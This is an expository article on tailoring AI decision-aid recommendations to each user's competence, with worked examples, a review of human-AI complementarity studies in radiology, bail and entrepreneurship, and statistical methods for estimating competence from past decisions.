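# Fitting AI advice to the competence of the person or group deciding

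## What it means to fit advice to the decision maker

A decision aid is a system that advises a person or group making a decision. Federal pretrial officers in the United States see a risk assessment before they set bail, doctors consult clinical decision support, and hiring managers read pre-employment assessments. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, treat all three as the same arrangement, in which an algorithm issues a recommendation on each case and a person with the final say accepts or rejects it.

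An AI decision aid usually shows the same recommendation to everyone who brings it the same case. An aid that fits its advice to the decision maker would also estimate how good the user is at that kind of case. This estimate would help determine whether the aid shows a recommendation, what it recommends, and how it presents the recommendation.

One reason to fit advice to the decision maker is that people helped by an algorithm often do no better than the person or the algorithm would alone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that reported the performance of people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16, a result researchers call outcome complementarity. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) describe two reasons it may not occur. There may be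 no potential for it, because one party is far more accurate than the other and both tend to err on the same cases. Or the person may waste the potential by relying on the algorithm where it is weak and overruling it where it is strong. Fitted advice may help with the second problem, but it cannot create potential that isn't there.

### Competence, and what it is not

Competence is the probability that a decision maker, unaided, decides a given kind of case correctly. It is measured unaided because the useful comparison is between the advice and what the person would have done without it. Competence is specific to a kind of case, so a radiologist has one competence for fractures and another for early tumours, and perhaps no overall figure worth quoting. A competence profile is a set of these estimates for different kinds of case, each with its uncertainty.

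"Correctly" presupposes a ground truth, meaning the right answer to a case as later events or a better method establish it. Ground truth is often imperfect or incomplete. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by an AI model and scored their answers against labels from high-quality human raters, so a "wrong" answer there is one that disagrees with better raters. A firm that hires learns how its recruits turned out but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a typical situation in which ground truth is available for past cases but not yet for the case being decided, which is why competence has to be estimated.

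Several other qualities get mistaken for competence. The closest is confidence, a person's own estimate of being right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the person is right. Someone who feels 90% sure about each of a hundred cases but gets only sixty right is badly calibrated. (The term also applies to machines. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking model answered each sentence 50 times, and its confidence, measured as the share of valid answers that agreed with the most common one, tracked its accuracy fairly well.) Because people can be badly calibrated, asking them how good they are is an unreliable way to measure their competence. Rich (1979) made this point in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, citing psychological work which suggested that people report poorly on their own thinking and describe themselves by whatever sets them apart from the group around them.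 For example, an average analyst surrounded by trainees may sincerely report being an expert.

Seniority may predict competence, but only in the way that Rich's stereotypes predict things, through assumptions about a group that should give way to evidence about the individual. Even people in the same profession can need different support. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example of two radiologists, one of whom may diagnose a chest X-ray better with a model's prediction in view, and the other after suggestions from senior colleagues.

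Preferences are harder to separate from competence because they can lead to the same decisions as poor judgment. McLaughlin and Spiess imagine a hiring manager who favours applicants he gets along with. He may be able to tell who would do the job best and still choose someone else, so his record of decisions will look like that of a poor judge. A liking for analytical thought is a different kind of preference, about how to reason, and people who have it can still be reliably wrong.

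Another factor is advice-taking behaviour, which is how likely a person is to accept a recommendation that contradicts their own view, whether or not it is right. It is often related to competence but distinct from it. In an exploratory analysis, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compared participants with more and less investment expertise as they received advice from an AI. The less expert participants moved further towards the advice on every behavioural measure. The more expert participants moved less but rated the AI higher on moral trust, so people can regard an adviser more highly and still follow it less. Whether it was better to move depends on whether the advice was good. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance and rejecting right advice is underreliance, so a person who accepts all advice has the worst possible score for overreliance and a perfect score for underreliance.

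### A worked example

Take an aid and two users, Alice and Bob, who face two types of case in equal numbers.

| Correct decisions | Type A | Type B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Alice, unaided | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Bob, unaided | 65% | 70% | 67.5% |

Assume that people follow advice whenever the aid shows it and otherwise decide as they would alone. If the aid shows its recommendation on every case, both users score 80%.

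A designer who knows only the average user can do a little better. Alice and Bob average 77.5% on type A, slightly above the aid, and 65% on type B, far below it. The best single rule is therefore to show advice only on type B. Alice then scores 90% on type A and 85% on type B, or 87.5% overall. Bob scores 65% and 85%, or 75% overall, which is less than the 80% he would get by always following the aid. A rule fitted to each person still shows Alice advice only on type B but shows Bob advice on every case, so Alice scores 87.5% and Bob scores 80%.

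| Rule | Alice | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on every case | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Advice on type B only | 87.5% | 75% | 81.25% |
| Rule fitted to each person | 87.5% | 80% | 83.75% |

For each kind of case, let *p* be its share of all cases, *a* the aid's accuracy on it and *c* the person's competence on it. The fitted rule shows advice exactly when *a* exceeds *c*, so the person's expected score is the sum of *p* × max(*a*, *c*) over all kinds. The common rule uses the average user's competence in place of *c*, so it makes the wrong choice when the aid's accuracy falls between the person's competence and that average, as it does for Bob on type A.

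Only Alice reaches complementarity, scoring 87.5% with the aid, compared with 75% on her own and 80% for the aid alone. Bob scores the same as the aid because he now follows it every time. Steyvers and Kumar ask why, legal and ethical considerations aside, a human should be involved at all when following the machine is the best policy, and based on these scores, there is no reason to involve Bob.

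The example relies heavily on the assumption that people follow every recommendation they see, which McLaughlin and Spiess make explicit. In their model, a recommendation takes one of three values: do it, don't do it, or no recommendation. The objective that matches the example, which they call triage, adds the outcomes of the aid's recommendations to the outcomes of the person's unaided decisions on cases where the aid makes none. They then add a correction, the response effect, because people ignore some recommendations and because the aid may change what they do even on cases where it shows nothing. For example, a manager who has learned when the system tends to flag applicants can infer something from the lack of a recommendation. As long as a recommendation never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, we can describe a person's behaviour on a case under a given rule by the decision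 they take when they see no recommendation and whether they comply when they see one. Competence concerns the unaided decision and advice-taking behaviour concerns compliance, and fitting an aid to a person requires some knowledge of both.

The benefit of fitting advice depends on how people comply with it. If Bob accepts a random half of the advice he sees, the fitted rule brings him to 73.75% and the common rule to 71.25%, so the benefit of fitting falls from 5 points to 2.5. Selective compliance, however, can favour showing more advice. If Alice's errors are independent of the aid's, the aid is right on three quarters of the type A cases that she gets wrong. Recognising those cases would gain her up to 7.5 points on type A from advice that the fitted rule hides from her, whereas following all of it would lose her 15. In McLaughlin and Spiess's online experiment, a simulated hiring task,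 people did best with the algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow advice selectively, when they were unsure.

### Four working parts

A fitted aid has four parts: evidence about the person, an estimate of their competence, a rule for choosing advice based on that estimate, and the person's reaction, which changes the evidence for the next round. Modiste, a tool built by Bhatt and colleagues, is a simple example. It starts with no information about a new user, so it sets the chance of error at 0.5 for every option, such as giving no help, showing a model's prediction, or showing the consensus of several experts. It picks an option, the person decides, and the system records whether the decision was right. It then re-estimates how often this person errs on similar cases under each option and chooses the one with the lowest estimated error, with an adjustment so that it also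 tries options on which it has little data.

The evidence in Modiste is a record of right and wrong answers, which is the most direct kind and often the hardest to get. Designers have also used less direct evidence. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a Microsoft prototype for Excel that kept a "competency profile" from session to session and updated it as users completed certain tasks or lingered over certain help topics. This behavior shows how familiar users are with the software, but not whether their spreadsheets give the right answers.

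The estimate of a person's competence can be rough, because the simple rule depends only on whether the estimate is above or below the aid's accuracy. Bob would still see the advice he needs if the estimate of his competence on type A were 9 points too high, but at 11 points too high the aid would stop showing him that advice, and his expected score would drop by 5 points overall.

Most of the design choices are in the rule, because an aid can do much more than show or withhold an answer. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that expert workers asked for compressed signals that would quickly support or challenge a judgement they had already formed, while less experienced workers wanted fuller rationales they could learn from. A rule also has to weigh the consequences of each option. In *When Actions Have Consequences*, Jameson, Großmann-Hutter and colleagues propose learning from data what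 each possible action of a system leads to, then choosing by how important those consequences are in the situation. In their demonstration, which used a simpler task than expert judgement, 24 students carried out spoken instructions given either one at a time or in a bundle. Bundles were faster, but with four steps and a distracting second task, 46.6% of the bundled sequences contained an error. Distraction had almost no effect when instructions came one at a time. Which method a system should use depends on how serious an error is compared with a few seconds' delay, and this can't be determined from an estimate of the person.

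Fitting advice to people is unstable because the advice changes what they do. During the Lumière research, experts in a separate room watched people work in Excel and typed advice that the users believed came from an experimental help system. Users often took even misguided advice seriously and began to try out the features it described. The experts took this to mean that they had guessed the user's goal correctly, and sent more of the same advice. An automated aid can make the same mistake if it treats acceptance of its advice as evidence that it guessed correctly.

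People also change with practice. Jain and colleagues found that unaided raters in their fact-checking task averaged 75.1% accuracy in an early wave and 82.7% in a later one. Between those waves, showing raters the search results and quoted evidence the AI had gathered improved their accuracy on the cases where the AI was least sure. By the later wave, this help made no detectable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdicts and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than giving them no help. Some of the rise in unaided accuracy may reflect which raters came back, since the waves drew on one pool of raters rather than a fixed group. Still, advice based on the early wave would have included help that the later raters no longer needed.

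The definition of competence creates another difficulty. Once the aid shows Bob advice on every case, his record gains no new unaided decisions. If practice raised his unaided accuracy on type A to 80%, above the aid's, the data would not show it unless the aid sometimes withheld its advice to test him.

### From library books to AI-assisted decisions

The idea of a machine that keeps a model of its user is about half a century old. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, argued that users often vary too much for a model of the typical user to suffice. Her program Grundy recommended novels. It assumed middling values on nearly everything for a new user, inferred from a first name like John that the user was a man, and revised its model as it learned more. Grundy modelled tastes, which have no ground truth, but Rich's list of things a system might record about its users already included their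 level of expertise. She thought an individual model was worth the trouble only if users differ and the system can vary what it does enough for the differences to matter. If, on each type of case, Alice and Bob had both been better than the aid or both worse, one rule would have served them equally well.

Management researchers tried to fit decision support to cognitive style, roughly the way a person prefers to take in information and reason about it. A 1973 experiment, *Cognitive Style and the Acceptance of Management Science Recommendations*, tested whether students' and practising managers' readiness to accept recommendations depended on their cognitive style and on the style of the written report. Ten years later, in *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs*, Huber (1983) concluded that the literature gave designers no satisfactory basis for guidelines and that more research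 of the kind was unlikely to provide one. *Cognitive Style and DSS Design*, a comment in the same journal, agreed but still saw a use for awareness of style while a system is being developed. Huber's conclusion does not carry over to competence, which has a measurable relation to whether the decision is right.

Work on adapting systems to users' expertise developed separately. Horvitz and colleagues recall that early versions of Pathfinder, a 1980s system for diagnosis in pathology, adjusted their questions and explanations to the user's expertise. Silver (1991), in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*, drew attention to how decision support systems steer their users' judgement, whether or not their designers intend it. A later study in that tradition, *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, found that guidance in the form of suggestions helped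 novices produce better recommendations, and that decisions improved when the novices then adopted them. When Microsoft turned the Lumière research into a mass product, the Office Assistant of 1997, it left out the stored profile, and the assistant that millions of people used did not reason about their competence.

Machine learning changed the problem because the makers of an aid that learns from labelled cases can measure its accuracy on each kind of case and compare it with a person's competence. Most of the work that compares the two directly dates from the 2020s. Fitting advice to the user's competence has also reached everyday software. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes a company's AI assistant that estimates a user's expertise, overall and by subject, and words its answers accordingly.

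AI developers can also use advice fitted to the decision maker, because they depend on people to judge their models' output, which gets harder as the models improve. Jain and colleagues did their fact-checking research with this problem in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving human raters AI assistance that complements their strengths, and warns that a persuasive explanation may lead a rater to always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater.

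## How much decision makers differ, and when that should change the advice

A competence profile is worth building only if people differ in ways that change which advice is best. Alice and Bob, the two users in the worked example, differ on both types of case, but a designer only needs to know how they differ on type A. On type B, both are worse than the aid, so both should see its advice.

### What a profile can add

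Suppose again that people follow all the advice they see, and consider one kind of case that some users handle better than the aid and others handle worse. Let *G* be the amount by which users beat the aid, averaged over all users, counting zero for those who don't beat it. Let *L* be the amount by which the aid beats users, averaged the same way. Showing the advice to everyone loses *G*, because the better users follow it instead of their own judgement, and showing it to no one loses *L*. Without profiles, the designer has to accept one of these losses and will choose the smaller. Perfect profiles avoid both, so they are worth the smaller of *G* and *L*.

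On type A cases, Alice does 15 points better than the aid and Bob does 10 points worse, so *G* is 7.5, *L* is 5, and a profile is worth 5 points. Type A makes up half of all cases, which accounts for the fitted rule's overall advantage of 2.5 points over the common rule.

If everyone is better than the aid, or everyone is worse, either *G* or *L* is zero and a profile adds nothing, however much people differ. *G* minus *L* equals the average user's competence minus the aid's accuracy, so the two are equal when the aid is exactly as good as the average user, and a profile is worth most at that point. As the aid improves beyond it, *G* shrinks, and so does the value of a profile.

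People don't follow all the advice they get, and considering it takes time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the person, and that experts can spend a long time resolving the contradiction. An aid that is only slightly better than its user may therefore do more good by giving no advice. The designer also has to predict who will benefit, which is the hardest requirement to meet.

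### Tasks where people beat the AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, but 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI.

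One study used the same experimental design for several tasks. In one, people looked for fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In another, people classified images of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

The fitted rule from the worked example would have hidden the AI's predictions from the people classifying birds, who would have scored 9 points lower without them. The people checking hotel reviews also gained from seeing the predictions, though they would have gained more by following all of them. Both groups should have seen the predictions, but only the people classifying birds should have been free to overrule them. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than an algorithm overall are also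 better at deciding when to trust it.

This evidence compares tasks, and a designer can learn how people in general compare with an AI on a task without profiling anyone. The finding about stronger people may also be out of date. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find, screen and code the studies. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone. But this time, people did much better with AI than alone only where the AI was stronger. This comparison is exploratory, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by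 hand at each stage, so it weakens the 2024 finding about stronger people without overturning it.

### Differences within a profession

A profile describes individuals, so studies of people doing the same job are better evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. A panel of five specialists supplied the standard for a correct diagnosis.

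The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability of rating a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. This measure separates a radiologist's skill from how cautious they are. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. About 48% of the radiologists improved.

Only 22% of the radiologists were at least as good as the AI, which limits how much a profile of competence could add here. Suppose that in some task 22% of users beat the AI by an average of 5 percentage points. *G* is then 0.22 × 5 = 1.1 points, the most that a perfect profile could add.

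A profile of who benefits from advice could be more useful, if it is possible to build one. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 radiologists from the same research project to try to find out who gained. They measured error as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between the probability a radiologist gave and the correct one. Each radiologist had read only a limited number of cases, so the researchers pulled the individual estimates towards the average, a correction called shrinkage. After this correction, error had fallen by an average of 0.47 points among the half who benefited most from the AI and risen by 0.36 among the other half.

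The AI's predictions helped some radiologists and harmed others. Yu and colleagues tried to predict which from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools, but could not. When they combined all three, the group predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the group predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09. Both figures have a margin of error of about 0.32, so a modest difference could still exist, but these data would not support a hospital's decision to give the AI only to its junior staff.

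Radiologists' skill without the AI did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error was associated with roughly 0.36 points of extra benefit, but this was due to regression to the mean. A radiologist who has bad luck on the unaided readings looks less skilled than they are, and will probably do better on the aided readings even if the AI doesn't help. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Anyone who builds profiles from past decisions can make the same mistake.

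How well people know their own accuracy is a promising predictor of how much they gain from AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

Two medical reviews from 2026 also don't show that seniority is a useful guide to who should have AI assistance. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* reports no significant improvement from AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* reports that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using it, after adjustment for scan type. That comparison doesn't show how much each group gained from AI, which a hospital needs to know when deciding who should have it.

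### Who should be free to overrule the aid

The case for treating decision makers differently is clearer among bail judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges see an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again before the case ends.

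Some judges release more people than others, so the researchers compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, but because judges were assigned to cases almost at random, the researchers could estimate this by extrapolating from judges who released more people.

Judges who overrode the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Of all the judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Years of experience again didn't distinguish the better judges from the worse ones. The two groups were also similar in demographics and political affiliation, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

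Angelova and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct policy for human oversight, because its effect depends on how skilled the people are. The best judges should keep their discretion, and most of the others would do better to follow the algorithm. Most of the available improvement doesn't require a profile of each judge, since following the algorithm's ranking in every case would remove the average loss of 2.4 points. Exempting the best tenth of judges would then add about a tenth of their margin over the algorithm, assuming equal caseloads. If they beat it by 3 points, exempting them would add 0.3 points across the whole court.

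In a field experiment in Kenya, AI advice harmed low performers, the group that a simple competence rule would have chosen to receive it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 entrepreneurs and randomly gave some of them access to a business assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers could not establish an average effect, but high performers gained just over 15%, while low performers did about 8% worse. They found that the gap came from which suggestions the entrepreneurs chose and how they carried them out, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received.

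Regression to the mean can't easily explain this result, because low performers without the assistant had the same chance to recover from bad luck as low performers with it. The result is therefore better evidence for a profile than the radiology data, since past performance predicted who would gain. Accepting or rejecting a diagnosis is also much simpler than choosing a business idea and putting it into practice, so a profile for open-ended advice may need to cover how well someone can select and implement suggestions. We don't know whether fewer or simpler suggestions would have helped the low performers.

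People can also respond very differently to advice even when the same advice is best for all of them. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the online group 71.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. By design, the AI was right 80% of the time. When it also highlighted the relevant words, the online group reached 76.2% and the tutors only 70.7%, because the tutors more often overrode correct advice. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI. Knowing each group's competence would not have changed the advice, but estimating how each group responds to advice would have shown that the tutors needed more persuading.

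### When the aid outperforms nearly everyone

As AI systems improve, more tasks may come to resemble the tutoring experiment. If the aid is better than nearly everyone at a kind of case, *G* is close to zero, and the best rule may be to always follow the aid. Profiling each user would then add work without changing the advice.

This objection is probably stronger than published experiments suggest, because the AI systems they tested are old. The X-ray classifier dates from 2019, the bail algorithm adds up points for a short list of risk factors, and the tutors' assistant was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Even so, these systems outperformed most of the people who used them. The objection is strongest for decisions, because in the studies that *AutoAnalysis* covers, generative AI working alone was significantly better than people at choosing from a set of options, but about as good as people at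 creating something.

An aid's higher average accuracy doesn't establish that everyone should always follow it, because a user may still be more accurate on some kinds of case. In the worked example, the aid is better overall than both of its users, but a profile still helps because Alice beats the aid on type A. Wolczynski and colleagues also conclude that a model with lower overall accuracy can be the better adviser for an expert if it is strong where that expert is weak. Their tests used real data but simulated how people respond to advice, so the size of the benefit with real experts is uncertain.

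A person who is less accurate than the aid may still have information the aid lacks. The X-ray classifier used only the image. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists' standard. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal combination of the radiologists' assessments and the AI's predictions would have an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

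The radiologists did not achieve this combination, and the researchers used a model of how people update their beliefs to work out why:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds before seeing the AI)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. Someone who weighs everything correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1. For the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. For example, evidence that favours disease by 10 to 1 should raise a radiologist's estimate of the probability of disease from 50% to 91%, but with a weight of 0.26 it raises the estimate only to about 65%.

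Underweighting alone would make the AI less helpful but not harmful. The harm came from a second mistake, which was that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it partly repeated what they had already seen in the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might notice a suspicious shadow and then see a middling prediction from the AI. If a real lesion would normally produce a higher prediction, this should be reassuring, but on its own it can look like further evidence of disease. In 22.5% of the readings the researchers analysed, the AI's prediction on its own pointed in the opposite direction from what it implied given the radiologist's own assessment. Seeing the prediction made diagnoses worse in those cases.

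Because of these mistakes, the best policy was usually to give a case to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. It assigned each case using only the AI's prediction, without a profile of the radiologist. When a missed diagnosis was serious enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases. The best algorithm in the hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, designed on the assumption that people would comply selectively, also needed no individual profiles. People using it did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone.

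Private information is therefore a reason to involve people, but it is a reason to profile them only if some use it much better than others. Bail judges seem to differ in this way. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled gave more to demographic factors such as race. In some fields, people may lose the advantage that private information gives them. The X-ray classifier lacked clinical histories because they are hard to collect and raise privacy problems. Radiologists would have less to add to an AI that could read them.

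**Values.** A person may also have aims that the aid's designers left out of its objective. This matters little for bail, because the law allows only one objective and Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they changed the definition of misconduct. They note that it matters more in sentencing and college admissions, where decision makers may weigh several aims. It also matters in medicine, where someone has to decide how much a missed diagnosis costs. In the radiology study, the AI should decide almost every case if that cost is below $100, and far fewer if it is much higher. But a competence profile doesn't measure a person's values, so this is a reason to give people authority over the decision, not a reason to estimate their competence.

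An AI can flag cases where its confidence is low, but not cases where it is confident and wrong, so someone else has to notice those mistakes. Chen and colleagues' data suggest that people can do this to some extent if they haven't seen the AI's answer. On the cases the AI got wrong, tutors working alone were right 48% of the time and the online group 46%. When people saw the AI's answer and written reasoning, these figures fell to 25% and 20%.

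Catching errors is also not enough if people reject too many correct answers. Out of 100 cases, the tutors working alone would correctly answer about 10 of the 20 that the AI got wrong, but they would miss about 20 of the 80 that it got right. Using their judgement instead of the AI's would produce about 10 fewer correct answers. People can improve on a stronger aid only if they can tell when they are likely to be right in a disagreement with it, or if they are reliably better at some kind of case that the designer can identify in advance.

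## Measuring competence from past decisions

The simplest way to estimate someone's competence on one kind of case is to count how many of the decisions they made without advice were right. This works if there are enough cases, the cases were about as hard as future ones, someone knows the right answers, and the decisions were the person's own. Real records often fail at least one of these conditions.

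### How many cases an estimate needs

Suppose a doctor has judged 20 X-rays of one kind and got 14 right, a score of 70%. Her competence could be well above or below that, because 20 cases leave a lot of room for luck. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The Wilson interval suits short records:

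(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *s* is the score, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. If the doctor gets 14 of 20 cases right, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so she could be no better than a coin toss or better than most of her colleagues.

The interval narrows slowly as cases accumulate. In longer records the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), so a margin of 5 points at an accuracy of 70% requires about 323 cases. A profile that covers ten kinds of case would need about 3,230 cases with known answers for each person, and the person's skill may change while the record builds up.

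An aid can often work with less information about a person's competence, because the simple rule depends only on whether the person is better or worse than the aid. In the worked example, the aid is right on 75% of type A cases, Alice on 90% and Bob on 65%. If the designer judged each of them by 20 type A cases, Alice would score below 75% only about 1% of the time. Bob would score 75% or more about 25% of the time, and the aid would then hide advice that he needs. People whose competence is close to the aid's accuracy are the hardest to classify, but misclassifying them also does the least harm.

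Designers can get more out of a short record by using what they know about other people. If the average doctor is right 70% of the time, a newcomer who gets 9 out of 10 right is probably good, but probably also lucky. Shrinkage corrects for this by adding the average to the record as if it were a number of extra cases:

estimate = (*n* × score + *m* × average) / (*n* + *m*)

With *m* set at 20, the designer adds 14 right and 6 wrong answers to the newcomer's 9 right and 1 wrong. The estimate is then 23 out of 30, or 77%. If the newcomer keeps up her rate and reaches 90 right out of 100, the estimate rises to 87%, because her own answers now outnumber the 20 that represent the average.

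The right value of *m* depends on how much people differ in competence. In the standard model behind this formula, an *m* of 20 at an average of 70% means that people's true competence has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 5 points, *m* would be 83, and a record of 9 right decisions out of 10 would give an estimate of 72%.

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate overall but places exceptional people closer to the average than they are. With the same prior of 20 cases at 70%, the chance of wrongly hiding advice from Bob falls from 25% to 12%, while the chance of wrongly showing it to Alice rises from 1% to 4%. The estimates also depend on the comparison population, so using the average of a social group could give two people with identical records different advice.

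### Allowing for difficulty

Scores are comparable only if the cases are. A hospital that sends its hardest X-rays to its best radiologist may find that she has the lowest score in the department. Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, deals with this by estimating people's skill and the difficulty of each case together. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which compares people with AI systems at answering questions, gives the basic formula:

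probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − *d*))

In this formula, *s* is the person's skill and *d* is the difficulty of the case, both on the same scale. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. One unit more skill raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

Two doctors who have each been right on 70% of their cases can differ in skill if one had harder cases. If the first doctor's cases all had a difficulty of −1 and the second's all had a difficulty of 1, the formula puts the first doctor's skill at −0.15 and the second's at 1.85. On a case of difficulty 0, the first doctor would be right 46% of the time and the second 86%.

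The model rates a case as hard when people who do well on other cases get it wrong. This works only if different people decide the same cases, or at least if a chain of shared cases connects them. If only one radiologist reads the referred X-rays, the data can't distinguish a weak radiologist from a difficult set of X-rays.

The basic formula also ranks everyone on a single scale, with the more skilled person more likely to be right on every case. It can't describe Alice and Bob, since Alice is better on type A and Bob on type B. *Do great minds think alike?* also finds a single scale too limiting for telling people and AI systems apart. A competence profile therefore needs a separate skill for each kind of case, and each skill needs its own data.

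A person's skill at working with an AI may also need a separate estimate. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) uses item response theory to estimate each person's ability to work alone and their ability to work with an AI. The data came from 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without AI help. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23.

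Working well alone and working well with the AI were distinct abilities. People who were good at inferring what others know and think, which psychologists call theory of mind, did better with the AI but not alone. Northeastern University's account of the study describes participants who asked the chatbot for help with a question without telling it what the question was. Others explained that they were weak at maths and wanted a simple explanation. An unaided score is a poor measure of this difference, so a designer whose aid holds conversations with its users probably needs to measure both abilities.

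Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with high ability performed best overall but people with lower ability gained most. Otis and colleagues found the opposite among Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose task was far more open-ended. The percentage scale can also account for some of the larger gain among people with lower ability. In the formula above, a boost of 1.3 units raises someone at 50% to 79%, a gain of 29 points, but raises someone at 80% to only 94%, a gain of 14 points.

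A gain over working alone is also a weaker result than complementarity, which requires beating the AI as well. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that comparing people with and without AI can't show whether the AI added to people's own work or replaced it. A participant who pasted in each question and copied the answer would show a large gain, but it would mostly reflect the AI's ability. Participants probably do more than copy, though. In *ChatBench*, a dataset with results for 396 questions and two language models, an AI's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it.

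### When the right answers are missing

Every method so far assumes that someone can mark each decision right or wrong. Without a proper answer key, people usually judge decisions by their outcomes, and *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that this measures the wrong thing. A decision can be sensible given what the person knew and wanted and still end badly. According to the paper, outcomes fairly measure decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the person has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

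For example, a judge who releases only defendants with a 10% risk of misconduct will look wrong on about a tenth of them, even if every release was justified. This matters little when the designer compares judges who see similar defendants over many cases, because chance affects them all about equally. It matters more when a record has only 20 cases, or when one judge handles riskier defendants than another.

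Often a decision prevents the outcome needed to judge it, as when a firm turns an applicant away. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, which *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes as common in consequential decisions. It can make the less competent of two decision makers appear more competent.

Suppose two managers each assess 100 applicants, of whom 50 would do well in the job. The first manager hires 20 people, and 18 of them do well. The second hires 50, and 40 do well. Only the performance of the people hired is visible, and by that measure the first manager is right 90% of the time and the second 80%. But the first manager turned away 32 good applicants, so only 66 of her 100 decisions were correct. The second turned away 10, so 80 of his decisions were correct.

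Measuring the aid's own accuracy raises the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such records estimates how likely an outcome is for a person whom a human has already selected, rather than for any given person. A designer who compares a manager with a hiring algorithm may therefore be comparing two figures that both leave out the rejected applicants.

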